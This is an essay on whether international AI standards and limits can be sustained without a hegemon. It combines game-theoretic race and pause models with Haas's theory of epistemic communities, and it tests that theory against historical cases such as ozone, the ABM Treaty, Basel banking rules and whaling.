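Measurement standards may change from a simple coordination problem among government institutes into a collaboration problem once the results have consequences, even if the tests stay the same. Suppose regulators can keep a model off the market if it scores high on a test of dangerous abilities. A government with a successful AI company at home would then gain by scoring that company's models leniently while other governments scored theirs strictly.

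Process standards pose different problems depending on who is negotiating. The few states that host frontier labs face a collaboration problem, because each benefits if all labs undergo serious outside review but gains a little more if its own labs get a superficial one. The problem between those states and the rest of the world is closer to suasion. Countries without a frontier lab give up little by demanding strict audits, and the host states can refuse. The September 2026 appeal for binding measures, which neither the United States nor China signed, fits this pattern.

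Limit standards are the most disputed case. They are a collaboration problem if a state would secretly break the limit even when it was certain its rival was complying. But a state that sincerely fears losing control of its own AI might not want to break it. If the payoff for cheating on a partner that complies falls from 5 to 2 in the example above, and the other payoffs stay the same, cheating on that partner becomes worse than complying, so the problem is one of assurance. A state will then comply if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to comply.

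Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model this possibility for two AI companies and suggest that it may also apply to states. Each company advances its technology until it decides to stop, and then can't restart. The further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, each company prefers to continue regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. The type of problem therefore depends on how dangerous the technology is.

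If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. But if they find out slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Slow detection can therefore make an assurance agreement fail too.

When each company thinks its rival may be too reckless ever to stop, the outcome also depends on how much they trust each other. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the companies may either stop at once or race to the end, and somewhat faster detection can make things worse because each company is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

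Public statements don't show which problem the labs face. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer that everyone stopped. To identify the problem, we would need to know whether the labs would stay stopped if they knew that their rivals had stopped and that nobody was checking on them. Amodei's remark that an "enforceable agreement" would be very hard to get suggests he doubts that everyone would.

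In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when AI capabilities get ahead of it. Suppose, for example, that both companies' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced, and that safety research supports half that speed. Keeping pace with safety research lowers their profit growth by 5 percentage points a year. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both companies do better by keeping pace with safety research once that risk is above 5% a year.

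In the model, racing is the only stable outcome when risk is low. At intermediate risk, both racing and mutual restraint are stable, and at high risk, mutual restraint remains stable but unconditional racing does not. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their internal progress for a while, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The companies in the model care only about their own profits, so restraint at high risk doesn't depend on goodwill.

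### When knowing more about a rival is dangerous

Even if slow detection is harmful, more information can make a race more dangerous, according to an influential early model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team succeeds. With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

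Take two teams whose capabilities lie anywhere between 0 and 2. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 0% | 0% |
| **Only their own capability** | 33% | 19% |
| **Both capabilities** | 42% | 23% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has no reason to reduce its safety. With enmity 1, reducing its safety by 0.1 would raise its chances of winning and of causing a disaster by 5 percentage points each. When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take risks. When teams know both capabilities, the danger comes from close races. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 has to reduce its safety to 0.3 to keep its rival from overtaking it, and then has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

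The ranking has exceptions. When enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill, the race can be safer if everyone's capability is public than if it is private.

The model also assumes that whoever has the higher score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relax this assumption for two states developing a dangerous military technology. They introduce "decisiveness", which measures how reliably a small lead turns into victory. At a decisiveness of 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead in performance wins about 65% of the time.

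More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by sacrificing safety. Knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety to win when they discover that they are close. In the paper's main example, with very hostile states, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Complete ignorance, even of one's own capability, is still at least as safe as private knowledge.

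The paper's historical cases show the effects of both secrecy and openness. In the late 1950s the US Air Force, encouraged by Soviet boasts, believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviets' 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed everyone what the Soviets could do and started a race between close competitors. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and avoided provoking a race. The cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence that it is right.

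Uncertainty may also help negotiators. The political scientist Oran Young argued that states agree more readily when they don't know how a rule will affect them later, because each then has reason to want a rule it could accept in any position. A government that is sure of winning the AI race has less reason to agree to such a rule than one that might come second.

The states in both models can't make an agreement or punish anyone for breaking one, so information affects only how hard they compete. This limits what the findings imply for evaluators, whose work is to discover what AI systems can do. An agreement requires information about compliance, which is different from information about capability. Ideally, an evaluator could confirm that a state had stayed below a limit without revealing how close the state was to it.

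### Shared and divided interests

Rival states are said to share a few risks from AI. Loss of control over an advanced AI would hurt the country that built it along with everyone else, and accidents could do the same. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of risky technology races, mentions a crisis that escalates unintentionally and uncontrolled proliferation. Proliferation matters because neither Washington nor Beijing would gain if terrorists could use AI to make a biological weapon.

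The states are divided mostly by the value of being ahead. Relative gains matter here because a lead could bring military superiority and bargaining power.

Whether racing serves a state's interest depends on how the risk of catastrophe compares with the advantage of winning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people, does not serve a state's interest. A state that races is betting that it can prevent disaster with less safety work than a slower pace would allow. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and weighs it against a winner's advantage that ranges from none to total. It concludes that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The rivals may also not be equally keen to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk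 of an AI Race* (2026) judges that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to combine shared and divided interests. It models a pause between a leading and a following AI power. In the main example, each government values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control unless one side succeeds in advancing secretly. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances secretly and 40% if both race. After subtracting development costs, a government gets 2.5 from a joint pause, 3.2 from a successful secret advance and 1.0 from an open race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though both governments accept that racing is extremely dangerous.

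A state no longer gains by cheating once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32%, which is surprisingly low and the same as in the repeated game. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up sooner. The following state would need 12 months to reach the leader's level if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two. As the time to react shrinks, the states have to pay for more monitoring. After about 19 months, that monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them.

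Halving the cost of monitoring would make the agreement last almost 32 months, while doubling it would prevent any agreement. Gan says the values given to survival and control aren't based on evidence, so these durations are only illustrative. The more important point is that an agreement can expire even when neither state has moved ahead and both are as worried about AI as when they signed.

### The cognitivist objection

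Cognitivists object that all these calculations take a state's interests as given. If one government thought AI carried no risk of catastrophe, and Gan's other numbers stayed the same, a joint pause would be worth 2.8 to that government, a successful secret advance 4.2 and an open race 2.2. Its gain from cooperating would fall from 1.5 to 0.6, and deterring a secret advance would require a 70% chance of catching it in time. Even in the first month, the burden of the necessary monitoring would exceed what the pause is worth to that government. A change in one government's belief about the danger would therefore make the agreement impossible, even with the same balance of power.

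Neoliberals can reply that Keohane held interests fixed on purpose, to see what institutions add. The sceptical government still wants survival and control, and disagrees only about how to get them. In a book they later edited together, Keohane and Judith Goldstein accepted a larger role for ideas. Its case studies found that interests and power could not explain important historical changes on their own, and Goldstein and Keohane suggested that a shared idea can help states choose between several acceptable agreements.

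The stronger reply is that states may still be tempted to cheat after experts have persuaded them of the danger. In Gan's original example, both governments believe that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, yet each would still advance secretly if it expected to get away with it. Even if experts convinced every official in both governments of that figure, the experts would still need some way to detect cheating.

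But a different belief could remove the temptation to cheat. Suppose both governments believed that a secret advance by one side carried a 35% risk of catastrophe instead of 20%. Cheating would then be worth 2.45, slightly less than the 2.5 from complying, and the collaboration problem would become an assurance problem. Hasenclever and colleagues propose combining theories in a similar way, using the milder form of cognitivism to explain where interests come from and rationalist theories to explain how states act on them. For a limit on AI, experts would therefore have to persuade both governments that even winning the race is too dangerous, and each government would have to know that the other believed it.

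## The knowledge-based answer: experts shape what states take their interests to be

A government can't judge what it would gain from a limit on AI until it has some idea of what a model might do without that limit, and few ministers can work that out for themselves. The experts who explain it to them therefore influence what the country takes its interests to be.

The political scientist Peter Haas developed the best-known theory of how experts shape states' interests. In *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on experts and international policy, Haas (1992) argues that experts can change what states aim for as well as how they pursue it. If he is right, a standard might form among states that did not start out wanting the same thing, and might last without a hegemon.

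### What makes experts an epistemic community

Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to the knowledge policymakers need about it. Its members have four things in common:

- values that give them a reason to act, such as the belief that nobody should release a model that could help terrorists build a weapon;
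- causal beliefs about what produces the problem and what each policy would do about it, such as the belief that outside testers catch dangers a developer's own staff miss;
- tests of validity, by which they decide among themselves whether a finding holds up, such as the rule that another team must be able to reproduce it;
- a policy aim, meaning a set of practices they want to apply to the problem, such as outside testing before release.

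Many groups have some of these features. Haas sorts them by whether their members share values and causal beliefs.

| | Shared causal beliefs | No shared causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared values** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **No shared values** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, government agencies and coalitions of agencies |

Computer scientists as a whole are a profession, since they share much of their knowledge but disagree about how society should use it. A smaller group of them who wanted the same policy for the same reasons could be an epistemic community, as Haas says Keynesians could be within economics. Members of a campaign against AI share values but may have different ideas of how AI would cause harm. According to Haas, officials in a ministry work largely to protect its mission and budget.

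Experts differ from lobbyists most clearly when new evidence contradicts their beliefs. Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermine their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would stay in it. He also thinks experts can resist pressure to go beyond their evidence. For example, C. Everett Koop, a US Surgeon General, personally opposed abortion but refused to oppose it publicly on medical grounds.

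There are usually few members, and they don't have to be natural scientists, meet formally or live in different countries. But Haas expects a network that crosses borders to have stronger and more lasting influence than a national one.

### How experts gain influence

Haas's mechanism has three parts: uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation.

In Haas's theory, a government is uncertain about what its own choices will lead to, whereas neoliberals focus on its uncertainty about whether its partner will cheat. Its leaders may be able to list the possible consequences of releasing a powerful model, but they can't assign probabilities to them. Better spying would not help much, because they don't understand how the technology works or what its effects would be.

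Leaders don't always notice when they don't understand a problem. They often seek advice only after a shock, such as an accident or a failed policy. Experts sometimes cause the shock themselves by publishing an alarming finding. A shock also makes power harder to use, because leaders may no longer know who their allies are or which policy would keep them in office, and their usual procedures may have stopped working. They are then more likely to listen to someone who seems to understand the problem.

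The experts then interpret the problem by explaining what causes it, what each policy would probably do, and how the problem affects other fields. Their explanation may give a government reasons to want something it had not wanted before. It also narrows the choices, because busy people tend to settle for the first option that seems good enough. Suppose experts tell a minister that the realistic options are outside testing, a licence or a ban on certain kinds of training. The minister still decides, but is unlikely to look for a fourth option, such as letting companies certify themselves.

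The advice can reach other states if experts in several countries advise their own governments at the same time. A government that has been persuaded can also spread it to others. According to *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), this happened when the ideas of an American expert community shaped international nuclear arms control.

Governments easily forget advice, but experts have lasting influence when they take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, where they write background papers and brief diplomats. There are many such posts; by Haas's figures, the average country had about 12 ministries in 1950 and nearly 18 in 1975.

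Hasenclever and colleagues list this bureaucratic power as a condition of influence, along with uncertainty among policymakers and strong consensus among the experts. They quote Haas's earlier finding that persuasion explained a small part of the wider scope of the Mediterranean pollution agreement, but that governments complied because the experts had gained power inside them. So even in Haas's own case, the experts needed the power of officials, though not that of a hegemon.

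### What Haas claims

Haas claims that once experts' ideas have taken hold in institutions, cooperation "may persist even though systemic power concentrations may no longer be sufficient" to make countries coordinate. This is the theory's strongest support for the idea that expertise can sustain a standard without hegemony.

The claim is fairly modest, though. Haas says only that existing cooperation, which a hegemon may have founded, can survive a loss of power. He doesn't say that states will keep a standard once they have concluded that it is bad for them.

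A few pages later he adds that the extent to which states follow experts "remains strongly conditioned by the distribution of power internationally". This fits awkwardly with his suggestion that persistent cooperation can be independent of that distribution. We can reconcile the two if power sets the limits and experts influence what states do within them. A great power may be able to wreck a testing standard, for example, but as long as it doesn't, the experts can determine what the standard contains and whether officials keep using it.

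Adler and Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program*, concede more to the realists. They write that experts' influence persists mainly through the institutions they help create, and that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that experts helped develop. The practices still need the backing of some government, though not necessarily a hegemon.

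Experts who agree can also be wrong. Haas wants to explain their influence, and he treats their consensus only as accepted belief.

Expert agreement does not always favour cooperation either. In talks on international commodity arrangements, the experts came to agree that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the effort collapsed. Haas also admits that researchers had not explained how to persuade a reluctant state to accept a causal claim that supports policies against what it sees as its interests. This is a serious gap for anyone hoping to limit AI, since a state that expects to win the AI race has an obvious reason to be reluctant.

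### Two meanings of "without common interests"

States may lack common interests before they accept what experts know, or their interests may remain opposed even after they have all accepted it. Haas's theory applies to the first case but gives no reason to expect cooperation in the second.

Suppose two states care only about which of them is ahead in AI. A lead is worth 2 to the state that has it and −2 to the other, though these numbers are invented. If both race, or both accept a limit, neither gets ahead. The top row of the table shows their payoffs. The bottom row shows the payoffs after experts have convinced both states that racing also does harm, which lowers each state's payoff by 1 if one state races and by 2 if both do.

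| What both states believe | Both accept a limit | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the lead matters** | 0 each | 2 for the racer, −2 for the other | 0 each |
| **Racing also harms both** | 0 each | 1 for the racer, −3 for the other | −2 each |

In the top row the states have no common interest. Whatever one gains the other loses, and a limit is no better for either than an open race. After the experts persuade them, each is better off by 2 with a limit than with an open race, although the balance of power and the value of a lead haven't changed. Cheating remains a problem, because a state that secretly races while the other complies gets 1 instead of 0.

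Joseph Nye distinguishes simple learning, in which a state finds better means to its existing goals, from complex learning, in which the goals themselves change. Hasenclever and colleagues cite his account of the Cold War, in which new beliefs about nuclear weapons turned a zero-sum contest between the superpowers into one where both could gain from cooperating.

Now suppose one state is so far ahead that an open race would give it a lead worth 3 and leave its rival worse off by 3. Both accept that the race would also harm each of them by 2. The leading state expects 3 − 2 = 1 from racing and 0 from a limit, so it would rather race, and hearing again about a danger it already accepts won't change its mind. Its rival expects −3 − 2 = −5 from racing, so it might offer the leader something in return for accepting the limit. But if the rival has nothing the leader wants, their interests remain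 opposed.

If "without common interests" means that states' interests stay opposed even after they learn from experts, experts can't sustain a standard by the means Haas describes. If it means that states lacked common interests beforehand, it is still an open question whether experts can create them and whether they can last without a hegemon.

The experts' task is harder without a hegemon. Hasenclever and colleagues report Haas's later observation that knowledge can help form a regime even if some states don't share it, provided there is a hegemon. Without one, the experts have to persuade every state whose cooperation the standard needs. For a limit on the most capable models, they would have to persuade at least the American and Chinese governments, and their successors.

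### Weak and strong cognitivism

Hasenclever and colleagues class Haas's theory as weak cognitivism, the milder form that they would combine with rationalist theories. "Weak" here means that the theory departs less from realism and neoliberalism than strong cognitivism does, not that its argument is poor.

Weak cognitivists give two explanations for why regimes last. As long as experts agree, they can defend a regime as the best way to deal with the problem, though the regime may collapse if they stop agreeing. Rules can also keep an idea influential for decades after people have stopped believing in it, as Judith Goldstein and Robert Keohane observed.

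This kind of habit is likely to protect some AI standards better than others. Dunlop's *Epistemic Communities* (2011) suggests that officials may adopt established experts' advice without much thought, especially where the subject is technical and the political stakes are low or hidden. Governments might plausibly treat scoring methods this way, but not a limit on what their leading companies may train.

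Strong cognitivists see states as members of an international society whose rules partly make them what they are, rather than as separate actors calculating their own gains. The rules of football don't cause a player to shoot, but without them there would be no such thing as a goal. Similarly, a state can claim legitimate self-defence only because others share an idea of what that means. States therefore often consider what is appropriate, and not only what they would gain.

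Strong cognitivists therefore explain compliance differently. When a state breaks a rule, other states usually ask it to explain why, even if they don't retaliate. They may accept the explanation, change the rule, or reject the explanation and impose sanctions. A government is more likely to feel bound by a rule it considers legitimate, particularly one that fits with rules it already accepts. Alexander Wendt adds that long cooperation can change how states see themselves and lead them to care about one another's legitimate interests.

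If the strong cognitivists are right, a standard could survive even between states whose interests remained opposed, because each might regard it as binding. But the standard would then survive because it was legitimate, and experts would matter only to the extent that they had helped make it so. Critics doubt that international institutions are developed enough to change states' identities much. This is an even bigger problem for AI standards, most of which are only a few years old.

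The theory also has an internal problem. Nobody can rely on a rule if states constantly renegotiate what it means, but if states hardly ever accept excuses for breaking it, they'll behave much as neoliberals expect.

### Experts as allies and advocates

A government that has already chosen a policy can look for experts who agree with it. Haas accepts that leaders sometimes seek advice to justify such a policy and to have someone to share the blame if it fails. But he argues that experts brought in for political reasons may still impose their own views and lead the government towards goals it did not have at first.

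Dunlop distinguishes epistemic communities that formed on their own from "governmental" ones, whose members politicians select to justify a decision or to take the politics out of an emotive issue. In a governmental community, the politicians have already chosen the ends and want experts to supply the means. Dunlop's study of hormone growth promoters partly supports Haas's reply. The relationship between European Commission officials and their experts was based mostly on calculation at first, but socialisation became more important later.

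However, Dunlop found that European and American expert communities interpreted the same evidence on hormones differently, and that governments used these communities to justify different policies. Experts can therefore make an international standard harder to reach when each side has its own scientists to cite.

Haas recommends testing whether experts influenced a decision by tracing what officials believed and did before, during and after the experts' involvement, and by comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. In AI, the best evidence would be a government that changed its policy after hearing the experts, while governments that had not heard them kept theirs.

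Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, goes further and treats experts as participants in the bargaining. On this view, an epistemic community is a natural coalition of believers whose interest is to get their policy adopted. To succeed, they have to find allies and become a winning coalition. They can also change the zone of possible agreement, the range of terms that every party prefers to no deal.

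Suppose one government will accept at most two weeks of outside testing before a company releases a model, and another insists on at least four, so they can't agree. If experts convince the first government that the dangers justify up to six weeks, any period from four to six would be acceptable to both. The experts may prefer a particular length within that range and present the evidence in a way that favours it. Shared knowledge makes a deal possible in this example but doesn't determine its terms. Sebenius complains that scholars overlook how terms are set when they treat cooperation as all or nothing.

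Experts' advice can still have value when they have an interest in getting a policy adopted. Haas can still distinguish them from lobbyists if they would drop the policy when the evidence turned against it. But that is hard for people who have built their careers on the policy, and shared training may not remove their other loyalties. Dunlop cites a survey of US and EU nuclear scientists which found that their political values and national context both affected which policies they preferred.

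Experts may also have least influence on the questions that matter most. Haas himself reviews earlier research that found scientists had only slight and short-lived effects on American policy. That research also found that states were no more willing to give up their autonomy on technical matters than on security, and that informal links between officials of different countries weakened as issues became more prominent. Ronald Krebs likewise doubts that leaders get their understanding of basic issues in international relations from expert communities, even if they rely on experts for technical details. A limit on AI would involve both basic issues and technical details.

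### Cohesion and professionalism

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, answers some of these doubts by revising the theory. Cross points out that many experts already work inside government, though critics often picture them as outsiders trying to get a hearing. These experts may be diplomats, judges or generals as well as scientists, and they can form an epistemic community if they pursue shared aims that go beyond their official duties.

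Cross also argues that scholars should ask how strong a community is, and not only whether one exists. Strong communities are cohesive, and Cross traces their cohesion to professionalism, which has four measurable elements:

- how competitively the profession selects its members, and how thoroughly it trains them;
- how often the members meet, and how good the meetings are, with small informal ones especially valuable;
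- how far they share professional norms, including ways of reaching a consensus;
- how far they have a common culture and identify with one another.

A community can be weak on one of these and still be strong overall. Cross hypothesizes that a cohesive group has more influence, partly because its members can overcome their initial disagreements and present a common position. For example, when senior military officers in the European Union receive firm instructions from their governments that contradict an existing consensus, they often stay away from the meeting and send their deputies to read the instructions out.

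The revision also makes shocks less important. Cross regards uncertainty as the normal state of international politics and does not expect experts' influence to rise in step with it. A crisis may prompt leaders to ask for advice, but they may listen only to groups that were already established. If so, AI evaluators' routine meetings in years without a crisis could matter as much as their response to an accident.

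The European evidence, however, comes from fairly favourable conditions. The officers represented states that already cooperated closely, and their similar training and careers made agreement easier. The evidence is therefore a weaker guide to what experts from rival states could achieve.

Cohesion can also do harm, because people who would rather miss a meeting than oppose the consensus may be slow to report a finding that undermines it. Cross argues that for governments to listen to experts, society has to recognise their knowledge but need not have proof of it. The American arms control experts, for example, could not test their theories of nuclear war, but policymakers treated the theories as proven. A cohesive group of AI experts could likewise persuade governments to adopt a bad test.

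It is also unclear how much cohesion a community needs. Adler describes the same arms control community as a collection of factions that shared common ground against their intellectual and political rivals. The community was still influential, which suggests that experts can disagree about much and still shape a standard, as long as they agree on the points it depends on.

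## What past cases show about expertise without power or shared interests

The best-known evidence for the theory is still the set of studies in the journal issue that Haas introduced in 1992, which covered experts' work on the ozone layer, nuclear arms, banking, whaling and the postwar economy. To fully support the idea that experts can sustain rules on their own, a case must meet four conditions: the experts agreed, no powerful state backed them, the states did not share an interest beforehand, and the rules lasted. Scholars writing in 1992 could hardly judge whether the rules would last, since the bank capital accord was four years old and the ozone treaty five, but three more decades of evidence are now available.

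### The Mediterranean

In the mid-1970s the states around the Mediterranean, some of them enemies, agreed on a joint plan to reduce pollution. Two 1976 protocols covered dumping from ships and aircraft, and emergencies such as oil spills. A later protocol on pollution from land was more demanding because it covered each country's own factories and sewers.

No hegemon imposed these rules. France had the most advanced science and industry in the region but could not make Algeria or Egypt comply. The governments also had different interests. Algeria's leaders, for example, at first saw pollution control as a threat to the country's industrialisation.

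Haas's 1989 study, *Do regimes matter?*, argues that Mediterranean countries' pollution policies converged because the Mediterranean Action Plan empowered a group of experts. These experts used their government posts to turn their countries towards new objectives, and they worked together across borders.

The experts gained much of their influence after governments had already begun to cooperate, so the case is better evidence that experts can maintain and extend a regime than that they can start one. That makes it more relevant to sustaining AI standards, since several already exist in a modest form.

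The Mediterranean plan is still in force after half a century. Its benefits are harder to judge, because officials tend to choose measures that their ministries can carry out, and these may not be enough to protect the sea. Of these cases, it comes closest to cooperation without a hegemon or common interests. But the burden was not very great, and neither was the temptation to cheat, since a state that neglected its sewers gained no dangerous advantage over its neighbours.

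### Ozone and climate

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that protects the earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Ninety-three countries agreed in 1990 to phase them out, and every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol.

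The regulation of CFCs is the theory's most famous success, but the experts succeeded largely by winning over the most powerful actors. According to Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. They persuaded some individuals and took over some of the channels through which governments made decisions. But Haas considers their influence on the United States and on DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, most important, because it changed the situation in which every other government and company had to decide.

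Some of the ozone experts were themselves part of American state power. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the members Haas identified, includes scientists in Germany and Britain, NASA researchers, and two senior US State Department officials. One of these officials, Richard Benedick, was the chief American negotiator. When a senator asked him at a congressional hearing in May 1987 whether two pending Senate bills on ozone had helped in the talks, he agreed that they had.

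Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) argues instead that "knowledge brokers", people who moved between science and government, selected and framed uncertain findings for politicians. In this account, scientists did not simply hand over a consensus, and the case for precaution prevailed before the science was settled. In 1985 British researchers reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Nobody could yet explain it, so the negotiators left it out of their formal deliberations, but it frightened the public and probably the negotiators too.

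The timing supports Litfin. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003) recounts that major changes in scientific understanding came after governments had adopted the protocol. Even the projections they did use depended on a judgment about how fast emissions would grow, which chemistry couldn't provide. The models predicted 90% more harm to public health if emissions grew by 2.5% a year than if they grew by 1.2%.

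Neither reading explains why industry gave in so quickly. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, points out that ozone depletion was better suited to a technological solution than many other environmental problems, which gave companies a central role. Once a manufacturer could sell a substitute, it had much less reason to resist a ban and might even profit from one.

When governments began to negotiate on climate change, fossil fuels had no substitute comparable to those for ozone-depleting chemicals. Some negotiators and campaigners who had worked on ozone still expected a climate agreement to go much the same way. Scientists have since reached a far stronger consensus on climate than they had on ozone in 1987, through the largest programme of expert assessment ever, but the limits on emissions are weak. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrialised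 countries, but the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each state choose its own target and does not legally oblige it to meet that target. The United States has left the agreement twice.

Governments have been more willing to let experts decide how to count emissions. The Paris Agreement requires them to report emissions using methods accepted by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Experts have therefore produced a lasting standard for measuring emissions, though they failed to secure a binding limit on them. The difference is that counting emissions costs far less than cutting them. Weaker science can't explain it, since the same body of scientists supports both.

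### When strong states choose the experts

In three other cases, powerful states took up the experts' ideas early and carried them into an international agreement.

The case most like a limit on AI is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. American arms control experts had worked out that defences against nuclear missiles could be dangerous, because each side would build more missiles to overcome the other's defences. This was not obvious to the Soviet leadership. At a 1967 summit, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, dismissed the American case for limiting missile defences, but five years later both countries agreed to limit them.

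In Adler's account, the American government chose these ideas as its basis for negotiation, and they then spread to the Soviet Union. If so, rivals can come to share a theory even if they begin with separate experts. Realists can answer that Moscow had a selfish reason to sign, because it had come to fear that the United States would build the better defence. Both accounts could be true, since a state needs some theory of nuclear war to know whether a rival's defences threaten it.

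The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, including a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, which is an impressive record for a limit between military rivals. It ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew to build the defences the treaty prohibited. It also restricted the two sides less than a limit on their main weapons would have. Both could still deter an attack with their offensive missiles, so the treaty is not a clear exception to Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that major powers have not given up a powerful military technology without a substitute.

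John Ikenberry's study of the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War shows the limits of experts' influence. As Cross summarises it, British and American economists and officials who shared Keynesian views won over their governments during the negotiations that led to the 1944 Bretton Woods agreement. Haas treats the study as a limiting case because the experts could agree only on matters removed from everyday politics. Monetary issues were technical enough for them to agree on, unlike trade, and the trade organisation planned at the time was never created because Congress would not approve it.

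Even the monetary rules depended on American support. Exchange rates were fixed to the dollar, and the system broke down in the early 1970s after the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold. The International Monetary Fund outlasted the rules it was set up to serve by taking on other work.

One past case concerns capital requirements, which make a bank fund a minimum share of its lending with its owners' money so that the owners bear the first losses. During the debt crisis of the early 1980s, central bankers agreed that a run on one international bank could cause a global catastrophe. According to Ethan Kapstein's *Between power and purpose* (1992), they did not at first agree on what to do about it. Kapstein does not claim that they were an epistemic community in Haas's sense.

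The United States and Britain broke the deadlock in 1987 by agreeing on a capital standard between themselves. Banks from other countries needed access to New York and London, so their governments could not easily ignore the standard. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the main economies, published a proposal in December 1987 and an accord in 1988. Kapstein attributes the agreement to American and British power combined with a shared purpose. Beth Simmons, in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001), likewise treats the two countries as dominant in capital markets.

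The Basel rules later spread well beyond the banks they were meant for. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) uses evidence from eleven countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America to examine why governments adopt the rules where banks are small and have not yet expanded abroad. It finds that financial globalisation gives these countries strong reputational and competitive reasons to converge on international standards. A regulator may therefore adopt a rule without believing that it suits the country's banks, so counting adoptions would overestimate how many governments the experts had persuaded.

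The rules have lasted, but they did not prevent the financial crisis of 2008. In 2010 the committee replaced much of them with Basel III and set up a group to monitor how countries carried it out. Even a severe shared crisis did not lead governments to agree on everything. According to *Post-crisis reforms in banking*, they agreed on international standards for capital and for winding up failed banks, but not for the structure of banks.

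### Whaling, where a rule outlived its scientific support

In the case of whaling, a powerful state enforced a rule that the experts did not design. The International Whaling Commission began as a club of whaling states that allowed the large whales to become severely depleted. Better scientific advice helped change that, and in 1974 the commission adopted stricter procedures for managing the catch. In 1982 it voted for a moratorium on all commercial whaling.

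M. J. Peterson's *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling* describes three groups competing for governments' attention: the industry's managers, who had an economic interest; the cetologists (whale scientists), who were an epistemic community; and the environmentalists, who were a lobbying coalition. American efforts to secure compliance were central to both decisions, whichever group was ahead at the time.

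The scientists had less influence after the environmentalists prevailed. *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) describes how the commission became protectionist and polarised, with little regard for scientific advice. In 1993 the chair of its scientific committee resigned because the commission would not act on the committee's unanimous recommendation for managing catches.

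The moratorium, which took effect in 1986, still stands. But Bailey (2008) argues that the norm against commercial whaling never became institutionalised, partly because it was ambiguous and partly because no epistemic community emerged to support it. Several members kept hunting under legal exceptions, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling openly. American pressure could secure a vote and a good deal of compliance, but it did not persuade the whaling states that the rule was right. Bailey's explanation suggests that expert support helps a rule last, even though it cannot replace enforcement.

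### Engineers and voluntary standards

When fire destroyed much of historic Baltimore in the early twentieth century, crews came from as far away as New York and found that their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. Engineers have spent more than a century preventing this sort of problem, mostly without government orders.

The two main international product standards bodies, the IEC (founded in 1906, for electrical technology) and ISO (founded in 1947), are non-governmental. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) estimates that they account for about 80% of all international product standards. Around 60,000 people served on their committees in 2009, most of them from industry and at their employers' expense.

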